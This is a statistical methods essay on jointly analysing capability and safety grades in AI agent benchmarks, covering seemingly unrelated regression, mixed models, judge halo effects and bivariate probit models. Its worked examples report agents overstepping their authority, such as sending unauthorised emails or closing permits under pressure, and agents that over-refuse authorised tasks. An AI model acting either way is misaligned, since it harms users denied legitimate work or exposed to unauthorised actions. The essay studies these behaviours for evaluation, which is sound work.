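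Much of that correlation may come from the wording of the rubric. Plaut found that the original instructions for grading helpfulness in effect asked whether the agent had completed the task safely, and removed every reference to safety from them. In Plaut's data, the correlation between average helpfulness and safety grades across 28 off-the-shelf versions of language models is only +0.39 when Qwen 3 32B is the judge. The two studies also differed in other ways, since the safety grades of the same language models changed even though both studies used ToolEmu's safety evaluator. Still, an analyst should read the rubrics for both scores before fitting a model, because regression cannot separate two outcomes that share a definition.

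The newer *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar overlap on some of its 4,000 tasks. The tasks come in families of four that share tools and a workflow but differ in how risky the request looks and whether the agent has permission to carry it out. *AgentBoundary* also grades helpfulness and the safety of tool calls from 0 to 3. A safe refusal can raise both grades on forbidden tasks, where it can count as handling the task correctly, but on authorised tasks it raises S and lowers C. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones that looked risky. Pooling forbidden and authorised tasks would average two opposite relations between the grades.

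### One equation per outcome

Take a single language model with one run on each of the 144 cases. For case i, the two equations are

C(i) = x(C, i)′ β(C) + ε(C, i)

S(i) = x(S, i)′ β(S) + ε(S, i)

The vector x(C, i) holds the regressors for capability, which are known properties of the case such as the number of tools it requires, plus a 1 for the intercept. The vector β(C) holds their coefficients, and ε(C, i) is the error. The second equation has the same form for safety. The equations seem unrelated because ordinary least squares (OLS) can estimate each one alone, by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals. SUR links them by allowing ε(C, i) and ε(S, i) to be correlated within a case, and it assumes that errors from different cases are independent.

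Let Σ be the 2 × 2 matrix with the error variances σ(CC) and σ(SS) on its diagonal and the covariance σ(CS) in the other two places. Stacking the 144 capability scores on top of the 144 safety scores gives one long regression,

y = Xβ + ε

where y has 288 entries, β contains both sets of coefficients, and X has the capability regressors in its upper left block, the safety regressors in its lower right block and zeros elsewhere. The covariance matrix of the 288 errors is

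Σ ⊗ I = [ σ(CC) I, σ(CS) I ; σ(CS) I, σ(SS) I ]

Here I is the 144 × 144 identity matrix, the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies a copy of I by each entry of Σ. The off-diagonal blocks link the capability error on each case only to the safety error on the same case.

OLS gives all 288 squared residuals equal weight and ignores this connection. Generalised least squares (GLS) minimises ε′(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ I)ε instead, and the solution is

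β̂ = [X′(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ I)X]⁻¹ X′(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ I)y

The matrix in square brackets, once inverted, is also the covariance matrix of the estimates.

Σ is unknown in practice, so Zellner proposed a two-step estimator. The analyst first runs OLS on each equation and keeps the residuals. The average product of the C and S residuals over the 144 cases estimates σ(CS), and the average squared residuals estimate the two variances. The analyst then puts these estimates into the GLS formula. The analyst can also re-estimate Σ from the new residuals and repeat the GLS step until the estimates stop changing, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimates if the errors are normally distributed.

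Grades from 0 to 3 are not normally distributed. This matters fairly little for averages over 144 cases, but the regression also treats the steps between grades as equal. ToolEmu's safety rubric gives a grade of 1 both to a likely mild harm and to a possible severe one, so no regression on the grades can separate the two. If the scorer records only pass or fail, the analyst needs a statistical model for binary outcomes.

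### Why joint and separate estimates usually coincide

In an evaluation, the capability and safety equations generally have the same regressors. The prompt, the type of risk and the number of tools describe the run or the test case, and an analyst who thinks they affect capability will seldom be sure that they don't affect safety. When the regressors are identical, SUR gives the same coefficient estimates as two separate regressions, however strongly the errors are correlated.

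The proof takes three lines. Call the common matrix of regressors Z, so that X = I₂ ⊗ Z, where I₂ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Kronecker products multiply block by block, so

X′(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ I)X = Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Z′Z

X′(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ I)y = (Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Z′)y

β̂ = [Σ ⊗ (Z′Z)⁻¹] (Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Z′)y = [I₂ ⊗ (Z′Z)⁻¹Z′]y

In the last line, Σ cancels with its inverse, leaving the OLS formula (Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ applied separately to the capability scores and the safety scores.

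Intuitively, the correlation can help only if the C residuals contain information that would improve the estimates for S. But OLS makes the C residuals uncorrelated with every regressor in Z, so adding them to the safety equation cannot change its coefficients on Z. In the simplest case, where Z is a column of ones, both methods return the two average grades.

### What the joint fit adds

The covariance matrix of the estimates is Σ ⊗ (Z′Z)⁻¹. Its off-diagonal blocks contain the covariances between the estimation errors in the two equations, which two separate regressions do not estimate.

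Suppose both errors have variance 1 and a correlation of −0.4. The Breusch–Pagan test checks whether a residual correlation this large could be due to chance. (A different test, for unequal error variances, has the same name.) Its statistic is the number of cases times the squared correlation of the OLS residuals, 144 × 0.16 = 23.0. If the errors were uncorrelated, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 144 cases, any residual correlation above about 0.16 in absolute value exceeds this threshold.

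The correlation again affects the variance of combined scores, which is (1 + 1 − 0.8)/144 for the sum of the two averages and (1 + 1 + 0.8)/144 for their difference.

| | Standard error if assumed independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average C + average S | 0.118 | 0.091 |
| Average C − average S | 0.118 | 0.139 |

Assuming independence makes the standard error of the sum 29% too large and that of the difference 15% too small. SUR isn't needed to estimate just one of these, because regressing the sum or difference of each run's two grades on Z gives the same answer. The joint fit is more useful when people may disagree about the weights. The variance of a composite C + wS is (1 + w² − 0.8w)/144, so a single fit gives the standard error for every value of w. At w = 2, which counts safety double, assuming independence makes the standard error 21% too large.

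Health economists have the same problem with weights. A clinical trial may record the cost and health effect of each patient's treatment, and the two are often correlated. Willan, Briggs and Hoch (2004) proposed SUR for such trials, with one equation for cost and one for health effect, fitted to the same patients. Analysts then compute a treatment's net benefit, which is its health effect times the amount a health service will pay per unit of health, minus its cost. Health services disagree about that amount, so analysts report the net benefit over a range of values, and each value requires the covariance between the two equations. The weight w on a safety grade has the same role as that amount, although there is no agreement on how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth.

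The joint fit also allows tests across the equations. Bonagiri and colleagues explicitly instructed agents to quit when they could not rule out harm. Averaged over the 12 language models, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. They reported the two changes side by side, but the changes can also be tested jointly. For each case, the analyst subtracts the two grades under the standard prompt from those under the new one, then jointly fits two intercept-only equations, one for the change in safety and one for the change in helpfulness.

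Say the changes again have variance 1 and correlation −0.4, and that an instruction raises both averages by 0.14. Each estimate has a standard error of 1/12, or 0.083, so each is 1.68 standard errors from zero and neither is significant alone. The joint test of no change in either outcome uses the statistic

W = 144 × d′ Σ⁻¹ d

where d contains the two average changes. Here W is 9.4, well above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two outcomes, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would get 5.6 and miss the effect. When errors usually push the two grades in opposite directions, a rise in both is hard to put down to luck. A rise of 0.14 in safety with an equal fall in helpfulness would give only 4.0, because the noise alone often produces that pattern.

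Even in a joint test, a small estimated loss doesn't prove that there was no harm. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.215 in safety from the quit instruction and lost 0.015 in helpfulness, which Bonagiri and colleagues call negligible. With the standard error of 0.083 assumed above, the 95% interval for the change in helpfulness is −0.18 to +0.15. The practical conclusion still holds, because the gain in safety is far larger than any loss in that interval.

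### When the estimates become more precise

SUR improves the coefficient estimates themselves only when the equations have different regressors and the errors are correlated. For example, the number of tool calls a case requires might affect capability but not safety, with the two equations otherwise the same. With unit variances, the best prediction of a run's capability error from its safety error is −0.4 times the safety error. Removing the predictable part leaves a variance of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The variance of the tool-call coefficient therefore falls by 16% and its standard error by 8%, about the same improvement as adding 27 test cases. The safety coefficients don't improve, because their equation has no regressor that the capability equation lacks.

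The gain grows quickly with the strength of the correlation. At −0.8, the standard error would fall by 40%. With weak correlations and few cases, the noise in estimating Σ can outweigh the gain.

This gain in precision depends on leaving tool calls out of the safety equation. Longer tasks plausibly offer more chances to do harm, and if each extra call changes safety by δ, SUR biases the capability coefficient by 0.4δ, while OLS does not. I would not accept that risk for an 8% smaller standard error unless the design of the evaluation ruled out the effect, for example by varying something that only the safety judge sees.

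### When many language models meet each case

Plaut ran 27 language models on all 144 cases to collect training data, for a total of 3,888 runs. Plain SUR would treat these as 3,888 independent pairs of grades, but each case appears 27 times. A case with an obvious trap may lower the safety grade of nearly every language model, so its 27 errors are correlated.

Suppose differences between cases account for 30% of the variance of each grade after allowing for each language model's own average. The overall average for these 27 language models then has a variance of 0.3/144 + 0.7/3,888, which gives a standard error of 0.048. Plain SUR gives 0.016, a third of the correct value. If C and S were completely unrelated, the repeated cases would also raise the Breusch–Pagan test's false positive rate from 5% to about 28%.

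The remedy is to add a pair of item effects. In the notation of the four-part equation, but with c and e merged because each language model has only one run per case,

C(m, i) = μ(C) + a(C, m) + b(C, i) + ε(C, m, i)

S(m, i) = μ(S) + a(S, m) + b(S, i) + ε(S, m, i)

The pair b(C, i), b(S, i) comes from a bivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ(b), and the two errors of a run come from another with covariance matrix Σ(ε). Statisticians call this a multivariate linear mixed model. For one case attempted by M language models, with the two grades of each run next to each other, the covariance matrix of all the grades is

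J ⊗ Σ(b) + I ⊗ Σ(ε)

where J is an M × M matrix of ones and I is the identity matrix of the same size. Two grades from the same run share both terms, and two grades from different runs of the same case share only Σ(b).

That difference lets us separate the two sources. The covariance between one language model's capability scores and another's safety scores on the same cases estimates cov(b). Subtracting it from the covariance between the two grades of a single run leaves an estimate of cov(ε). In practice, software estimates everything at once, usually by restricted maximum likelihood, which corrects for having to estimate the averages as well.

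Two grades can have a correlation near zero because their item effects are positively correlated and their errors are negatively correlated. In Plaut's training data, the revised helpfulness grade and the safety grade had an R² of 0.01 across runs, which is a correlation of 0.1 in magnitude. Suppose the correlation was −0.1, and each grade had item effects with variance 0.3 and errors with variance 0.7. The covariance could then be +0.15 between the item effects and −0.25 between the errors, which gives correlations of +0.5 and −0.36. The item effects would be positively correlated because cases that are hard to complete are also hard to complete safely. The errors would be negatively correlated because, on any given case, the bolder run gets more done and takes more risks. Plaut did not report this split, so the one here is only an illustration, but an analyst could estimate the actual split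 from the 3,888 pairs of grades.

Messing fitted a mixed model with one outcome, treating items as random effects to generalise to other items. The language models and judges were fixed effects because researchers usually choose them on purpose. Fixed effects also suit a two-outcome model with a handful of language models. Treating 27 language models as random would allow cov(a) to be estimated, but less precisely than cov(b). A correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.14 across the language models, compared with about 0.07 across items.

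Plaut's results also show that the relation between helpfulness and safety depends heavily on which language models an analyst compares. Average helpfulness and safety were positively correlated across the 28 off-the-shelf versions. But Plaut also retrained four of the language models to be safer, more helpful or both, and the resulting changes in the two averages had a correlation of about −0.88 (R² = 0.77). Retraining a language model therefore mostly traded helpfulness for safety.

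The mixed model still assumes the same Σ(ε) for every case. Messing's analysis of safety labels on AILuminate gives reason to doubt this, since the variance between repeated gradings ranged from 0.001 for prompts about specialised advice to 0.033 for prompts about sex crimes. About 94% of the answers were safe, and most of the variation came from the few borderline ones. It is safer to let Σ(ε) differ between types of risk, or to resample whole cases to obtain standard errors that don't depend on it. The mixed model, like the paired comparisons, also assumes that two language models' remaining errors are independent.

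### One judge for both grades

Even a correctly specified regression describes the grades, not the behaviour behind them. If the same judge awards both grades, its general impression of a run can affect both. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920.

Suppose the true errors have variance 1 and correlation −0.4, and the judge's impression adds the same random amount, with variance 0.25, to both grades of a run. The covariance becomes −0.4 + 0.25 = −0.15 and each variance becomes 1.25, so the observed correlation is −0.12. The Breusch–Pagan statistic for 144 cases drops from 23.0 to 2.1, and the test fails to detect a real trade-off. If a different judge grades each outcome and their impressions are independent, the covariance stays at −0.4 and the correlation is −0.32. This is still weaker than the true −0.4, but the statistic is 14.7, so the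 test detects the trade-off.

The strength of the halo effect in LLM judges of agents is not well known. The best evidence comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit, compared LLM judges with two human raters who had scored several traits of the same essays. Raw correlations between traits were high, but good writers tend to do well on every trait, so the audit measured the correlation that remained after adjusting for essay quality. This residual halo was 0.07 to 0.36 for the LLM judges on one essay set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On another set it was 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Qwen3-32B, which Bonagiri and colleagues used as their judge, was one of two LLMs that exceeded the lower human figure of 0.53 on the second set. These figures changed considerably with the calibration method, and essays differ from agent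 transcripts, but the results suggest that LLM judges are no more prone to the halo effect than people are.

An easy precaution is to ask for each grade in a separate request, so that the judge cannot adjust one grade to fit the other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time for this reason. However, separate requests cannot remove a bias toward a particular style that affects both grades.

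Plaut's data allow a rough check of such tastes, because two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, graded both outcomes. If each judge favoured certain language models on both scales, C and S from the same judge should correlate more strongly than C from one and S from the other. Across the averages of the 28 off-the-shelf versions, the correlations are:

| | S from Qwen 3 32B | S from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
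| C from Qwen 3 32B | +0.39 | +0.20 |
| C from GPT-5 mini | +0.70 | +0.53 |

The two same-judge correlations average 0.46 and the two mixed ones 0.45, so they show no sign that the judges favour particular language models overall. However, the four values differ so much that a moderate bias could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over 144 cases also tends to cancel out halo on single runs, so detecting it would require computing the same four correlations from the run-level grades.

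Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, used separate judges for safety and task completion from the start. In their benchmark, a simulated user pressures an agent to overstep its authority, for instance by closing a building permit while a fire inspection is still pending. GPT-5.4 labelled each run safe or unsafe. For 2,688 runs by 12 language models, GPT-4o-mini judged how far the agent had completed the task. It did not see the safety label and was told to ignore whether the behaviour looked safe.

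Across the 12 language models, the rate of unsafe runs and the rate of full or partial completion had a rank correlation of −0.853 (approximate interval −0.96 to −0.55), so safer agents tended to get more done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unsafe in 0.9% of runs and at least partly completed the task in 53.6%, compared with 92.9% and 16.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The completion judge never saw the safety label, so it could not have copied it. But both judges came from OpenAI and read the same transcripts, so they may share some biases. The tasks may also explain the correlation. An assistant told to leave a permit open has arguably failed if it closes the permit, and a judge that reads the task description might mark it down for that even when told to disregard safety. Jia and colleagues report the relation only across language models, not within runs.

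Human annotators also rescored 160 of the runs for safety, two per run, without seeing the judge's label. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual annotators about as often (78.1% of comparisons) as the annotators agreed with each other (80.0% of runs). On task progress, pairs of annotators agreed on 75.6% of the same runs.

Other studies report human agreement in ways that are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found that human and automatic grades were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons for helpfulness and 96.7% for tool risk, but two scorers picking at random from the four grades would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *Athena* (2024), a study of methods for making agents safer, GPT-4-Turbo reached a kappa of 0.74 with human annotators on safety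 but only 0.38 on helpfulness. The annotators' kappa with each other on helpfulness was only 0.44, because they disagreed about what it meant. *SafeAgent* (2025), which tested agents on ToolEmu among other data, found the opposite order, with 0.51 for safety and 0.61 for utility. Neither outcome is consistently easier to grade, so each evaluation needs its own check against human grades.

To check whether the judge's errors on C and S are linked, the analyst needs runs on which people have graded both, because the analyst can't tell from the agreement rate for each outcome alone. On each such run, the judge's grade minus the human grade estimates the judge's error, and the covariance between the C and S errors estimates the covariance that the shared judge has added. Human raters have halo effects too, so different people should grade C and S on each run. With 160 rescored runs, the correlation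 between the two errors would have a standard error of about 0.08, precise enough to detect a halo as strong as those in the essay study's second set.

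## Two yes-or-no outcomes from the same agent run

Many agent evaluations record only whether the agent reached its goal and whether it broke a safety rule during the run. Let C = 1 if the agent reached its goal, and S = 1 if it broke no safety rule. Each run then falls into one of four cells: safe success (C = 1, S = 1), unsafe success (C = 1, S = 0), safe failure (C = 0, S = 1) or unsafe failure (C = 0, S = 0).

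### Four cells in practice

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They built 66 simulated scenarios around hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects. Throughout each run, a monitor tracked safety margins, such as the distance to a hot surface minus the minimum safe distance, and recorded a violation when a margin fell below zero. The last column shows how often a run would be both successful and safe if the two outcomes were unrelated, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the safety rate.

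| Robot policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Safe success if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 38% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 20% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 16% |

Lyu and colleagues found that failed runs were unsafe more often than successful ones, so a policy that achieves little is not necessarily safe. For OpenVLA-oft, 29% of failed runs and 12.5% of successful runs were unsafe. For ACT, the shares were 54% and 37.5%.

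Phone agents showed a different pattern in *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 agents on a benchmark of 1,312 tasks across websites, phones, household planning and robot arms. The phone agent AutoGLM completed 2.6% of its tasks and was safe in 42% of runs, but it failed the task in nearly all of those safe runs. GPT-4-1106-Preview had the highest safety rate in the study, 79%, but three quarters of its safe runs were also failures. Li, Lin and colleagues think the phone agents seldom got far enough to trigger a risk. In household planning, by contrast, GPT-5 completed 66% of tasks, and in 41% of all its runs it completed the task unsafely. GPT-5 also wrote the risky tasks and helped judge the runs, so its own results need particular caution.

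Publishing all four cells also lets readers check the arithmetic. In *BeSafe-Bench*, the row for the robot policy OpenVLA adds up to 130% because its unsafe-failure rate is printed as 51.67%, while the other entries imply 21.67%.

### Three ways to report the outcomes

Most benchmarks publish less than this, giving a safety score alone, two separate rates or a composite. A safety score alone was the most common choice among the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues coded. Coders can disagree about what a benchmark measures. For example, Li, Lin and colleagues list ToolEmu as having no measure of task performance, although it grades helpfulness.

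A safety-only score counts safe successes and safe failures together. Reporting separate safety and completion rates gives the row and column totals of the four-cell table, but not the individual cells. ST-WebAgentBench has 375 web tasks with policies on matters such as user consent, and its composite score, "completion under policy", counts only the safe successes. According to Li and colleagues, this score averages less than two thirds of the plain completion rate, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

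### What two separate rates leave open

Let p(C) and p(S) be the two separate rates, and p(CS) the rate of safe success. Safe successes cannot outnumber either the successes or the safe runs, so p(CS) is at most the smaller of the two rates. The share of unsafe failures is 1 − p(C) − p(S) + p(CS), which cannot be negative. Together these give

max(0, p(C) + p(S) − 1) ≤ p(CS) ≤ min(p(C), p(S))

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds, and every value between them is possible. The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of p(C), 1 − p(C), p(S) and 1 − p(S). The two separate rates therefore determine the joint rate closely only when one of them is near 0% or 100%. If both are 50%, the joint rate can be anything from 0% to 50%.

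Knowing how often a run is both successful and safe can change a ranking. In household planning, RoboBrain2.0 completed 55.3% of tasks and was safe in 36.0% of runs, while Qwen3-VL Instruct completed 57.8% and was safe in 31.1%. Multiplying the rates predicts safe success in 19.9% of runs for RoboBrain and 17.9% for Qwen. The observed rates were 19.9% for RoboBrain and 26.1% for Qwen. The percentages match counts out of 161 tasks, so the observed rates differ by ten tasks. That difference is within sampling error, so the data do not establish that Qwen is better, but they do show that multiplying the rates can put the agents in the wrong order.

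### A worked example with consumer assistants

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored both outcomes on runs of personal assistants that send emails, make bookings and spend money. They work for Wajo AI and were testing the company's own assistant, Fo. They compared Fo with three language models that had the same tools and a one-sentence instruction, and with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The businesses, the people and the user were all simulated.

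In each of the 60 trap tasks, something tempts the assistant to exceed its authority. For example, a user asks it to email a building manager, who replies asking it to contact a removal company. The user never agreed to that, so emailing the company is a violation. The assistant can ask the user for permission, but the user will say no. Each trap has a matched control in which acting is right, so an assistant that refuses everything cannot do well on both. Each system attempted every task three times.

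Fo's headline results, 71% completion and 94% of trap runs without a violation, come from different runs, because completion was measured on 104 other tasks. For the trap runs alone, Olieslagers and colleagues also report how often agents met the goal, how often they committed a violation, and how often they met the goal without a violation. The table compares the last of these, the joint rate, with its bounds for the three basic language models.

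| Trap runs | GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 103 of 175 (59%) | 131 of 174 (75%) | 121 of 169 (72%) |
| Goal met | 123 of 160 (77%) | 134 of 163 (82%) | 117 of 161 (73%) |
| Both: lower bound | 36% | 57% | 44% |
| Both: if unrelated | 45% | 62% | 52% |
| Both: reported | 48% | 66% | 56% |
| Both: upper bound | 59% | 75% | 72% |

All three joint rates are a little above the value for unrelated outcomes. However, the denominators differ, because the graders could not settle whether some runs had met their goals. The reported joint rate has yet another denominator (174 runs for GLM), since a run with a violation cannot be a safe success whatever happened to its goal. Of GLM's 15 runs with an ungraded goal, 14 had a violation, so leaving them out changes the safety rate as well. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the four cells for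 the runs with both outcomes graded:

| Runs with both outcomes graded | GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 83 | 115 | 95 |
| Unsafe success | 40 | 19 | 22 |
| Safe failure | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| Unsafe failure | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 160 | 163 | 161 |
| Safe success rate | 52% | 71% | 59% |
| Safe success rate if unrelated | 49% | 66% | 55% |

The positive association remains, and it may come partly from the design of the tasks. For example, an assistant that asks before sending an email avoids the violation and learns what the user wants instead, which helps it meet the goal.

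The definition of a violation matters more than this association. When the Wajo team read all 72 violations the graders flagged for GLM, they classed 34 as clear harms, 35 as disputable and three as grading errors. If only clear harms counted, GLM would have between 89 and 121 safe successes in the 160 runs instead of 83, depending on how many of the clear harms were among the 40 unsafe successes. The team had not measured how well the graders agree with independent human raters.

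The study also scored hazards inside longer errands, such as a price that rises above the user's limit at checkout. None of the six systems had an unsafe success in these errands, because the scoring counts any run with a violation as a failure. A joint model fitted to these runs would therefore show the strongest possible positive association between safety and success, however the agents behaved.

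### The bivariate probit

The bivariate probit applies the idea of seemingly unrelated regression (SUR) to yes-or-no outcomes. Ashford and Sowden introduced it in 1970 to study breathlessness and wheezing in coal miners. No published evaluation appears to have used it to model the capability and safety of language models, so the rest of this section draws on biostatistics.

Behind each outcome, the method assumes a continuous variable that nobody observes. For run i,

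C\*(i) = x(i)′β(C) + ε(C, i), with C(i) = 1 if C\*(i) > 0

S\*(i) = x(i)′β(S) + ε(S, i), with S(i) = 1 if S\*(i) > 0

The vector x(i) again holds the regressors, such as the type of trap. C\* can be thought of as the margin by which a run reached its goal, and S\* as the margin by which it stayed within the rules. The two errors follow a bivariate normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ. The variances have to be fixed because doubling C\* and everything that determines it would not change any outcome. The residual correlation ρ shows whether runs that go better than expected on capability also tend to do so on safety.

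Write η(C) for x′β(C) and η(S) for x′β(S). The chance of reaching the goal is Φ(η(C)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The four cells have the probabilities

P(safe success) = Φ₂(η(C), η(S); ρ)

P(unsafe success) = Φ(η(C)) − Φ₂(η(C), η(S); ρ)

P(safe failure) = Φ(η(S)) − Φ₂(η(C), η(S); ρ)

P(unsafe failure) = 1 − Φ(η(C)) − Φ(η(S)) + Φ₂(η(C), η(S); ρ)

Φ₂ is the cumulative distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, it is the product of the two separate chances. As ρ approaches +1, the chance of safe success rises to its upper bound, and as ρ approaches −1, it falls to its lower bound. Given the two separate rates, the model needs only ρ to determine the chance of safe success.

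If the runs are independent, the log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the cells the runs fell into. No formula gives its maximum, so software usually starts from two separate probit regressions with ρ = 0, computes Φ₂ by numerical integration, and adjusts all the parameters until the likelihood stops rising. It often estimates ½ log[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] instead of ρ to keep ρ between −1 and +1. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum gives the standard errors. If a task has several runs, the analyst should cluster the standard errors by task.

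Without regressors, the model has three parameters for three free cells, so it reproduces the table exactly. For GLM, the intercepts are 0.73 for C and 0.35 for S, and ρ is 0.24. ρ is 0.51 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary correlations between the yes-or-no scores are lower, at 0.14 for GLM, 0.30 for Claude and 0.23 for GPT, partly because an ordinary correlation cannot reach 1 when the two rates differ. With GLM's rates, its maximum is 0.73.

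An analyst who wants only the rate of safe success can count the safe successes directly. The bivariate probit is useful for estimating the effects of regressors, for example to test whether a change to the assistant affects either outcome. Fo's guardrails check a message before it is sent. Turning them on reduced violations from 20 of 173 trap runs to 10 of 172, while the share of goals met went from 87% to 88%. A bivariate probit with an indicator for the guardrails in both equations can test the two changes together, allowing for the correlation between their estimates. When both equations have the same regressors, fitting them jointly gives different coefficient estimates from fitting them separately, unlike in SUR, but the gain in precision is usually small.

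### Adding effects of items and language models

A ρ calculated from a pooled table partly reflects differences between tasks, as any pooled correlation does. In the robot study, scenarios with hot surfaces were hard for both task success and safety. ACT had its lowest rate of safe success (12%) and its highest safety cost in those scenarios. Safety cost measures how deeply and for how long a run entered the danger zones.

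The remedy is to put the four-part equation on the scale of the unobserved variables. For outcome k, language model m and item i,

η(k, m, i) = μ(k) + a(k, m) + b(k, i) + c(k, m, i)

and ε takes the place of the run noise e. Each of the pairs b and c gets a bivariate normal distribution with its own covariance matrix. With only three language models, it is better to treat a as fixed.

The item effects are unobserved, so the analyst must average over them to get the likelihood. For each item, the analyst multiplies the cell probabilities of all its runs at given values of b(C, i) and b(S, i), then averages this product over all possible values, weighted by their normal density. The analyst takes a further average over the language-model-by-item effects for each pair of language model and item. If a is random too, the likelihood no longer splits into a separate factor for each item, because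 all items share the same language-model effects. Analysts then usually use approximations or simulation.

Leaving out the c effects for simplicity, the correlation in a pooled table for one language model is

[cov(b) + ρ] / √[(var(b(C)) + 1)(var(b(S)) + 1)]

Suppose both item variances are 1 and the item effects have a correlation of 0.6. GLM's pooled value of 0.24 would then imply a ρ of −0.12, which has the opposite sign, as in the ToolEmu illustration. These variances are also invented. The real ones could be estimated from the Wajo data because each language model attempted each task three times, but that requires run-level records, not just totals.

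The multivariate probit extends the method to more than two outcomes, such as task success and several kinds of violation. Olieslagers and colleagues distinguish five kinds, including overspending and passing on private information. Adding task success gives six outcomes and 15 correlations between them. The probability of a run's combined outcomes is then a six-dimensional integral, which software approximates by simulation. In this study, each trap task tests for only one kind of violation, so the data can help estimate the five correlations between task success and a violation, but not the ten between different violations.

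### Working with odds ratios

A different approach measures the association by the odds ratio, which is

(safe successes × unsafe failures) / (unsafe successes × safe failures)

The odds ratio equals 1 when the outcomes are unrelated. For GLM it is (83 × 18)/(40 × 19), or about 2.0, so the odds of meeting the goal were about twice as high in runs without a violation. The standard error of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of 1/n over the four cells, where n is the number of runs in each cell. This gives the intervals below, which are too narrow because they treat the three runs of each task as independent.

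| | Latent correlation ρ | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 2.0 to 11.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.38 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 6.4 |

A full model has one logistic regression for C, one for S, and a third equation for the log odds ratio, so that the strength of the association can depend on task type. The two rates and the odds ratio determine all four cells. For a single table, the odds ratio is easier to compute and explain than ρ, and it doesn't assume normal variables.

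The probit is more convenient when there are random effects or more than two outcomes, because all the correlations belong to one normal distribution. Analysts who prefer log-odds often fit two logistic regressions with correlated item effects. That model assumes that C and S are independent within a run given the item effects, unless the analyst adds an odds-ratio equation or an effect shared by both outcomes of a run.

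### HiBayES and a second outcome

The closest existing tool is the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* (2025), a software package for analysing one outcome at a time. It uses a hierarchical model for data in which repeated runs belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. The model estimates effects at all levels together and pulls poorly measured effects towards their group's average. The package is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes which values are plausible beforehand, and returns a range of plausible values for each effect.

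The AI Security Institute developed it for evaluations with few items, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In one application, differences between two language models were significant in conventional t-tests, but the hierarchical model showed no meaningful ones. This does not prove the hierarchical model right, since nobody knows the true difference. Another application used GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that the agents tended to solve either always or never. A beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary between tasks of the same difficulty level, fit these results best.

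With a second yes-or-no outcome, each run would have one of four possible results instead of a pass or a fail. Each item, domain and language model would have two effects, one per outcome, with a covariance to estimate at each level. A bivariate probit would add ρ, the correlation between the two outcomes' error terms within a run. The results would then include a range for the rate of safe success and the probability that one agent beats another on both outcomes.

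The Institute names correlations across related tasks and domains as a possible extension. That would show whether language models that do well in one domain also do well in another, but would not by itself use the fact that two scores came from the same run. Priors also cannot make up for a small panel of language models. If the prior treats every correlation between −1 and +1 as equally plausible, data from three language models will barely narrow the range for cov(a).

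### One composite or four cells

Composites such as completion under policy use a rule simple enough to fix in advance, and they need no statistical model. Each run gets one yes-or-no score, so the usual paired comparisons apply. An agent that refuses everything scores zero, and an agent gets no credit for tasks it completes by breaking rules.

But a composite doesn't show which failure occurred. On the trap tasks, OpenClaw and GLM had similar rates of safe success (50% and 48%), but OpenClaw committed a violation in 26% of runs and GLM in 41%. OpenClaw ran with its own tools and prompts, so this compares whole systems. Someone worried mainly about unauthorised emails would have good reason to prefer OpenClaw.

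The choice depends on what each cell is worth. Any set of four values can be written as

value of a run = v + αC + βS + γCS

so the average value is v + αp(C) + βp(S) + γp(CS). If γ is zero, two separate rates are all a decision-maker needs. That might hold when a violation does the same damage whether or not the task succeeds. If a violation makes the completed task worthless, γ is positive and the joint rate matters. Completion under policy is the special case in which v, α and β are all zero, which means that a harmless failure is worth no more than a harmful one.

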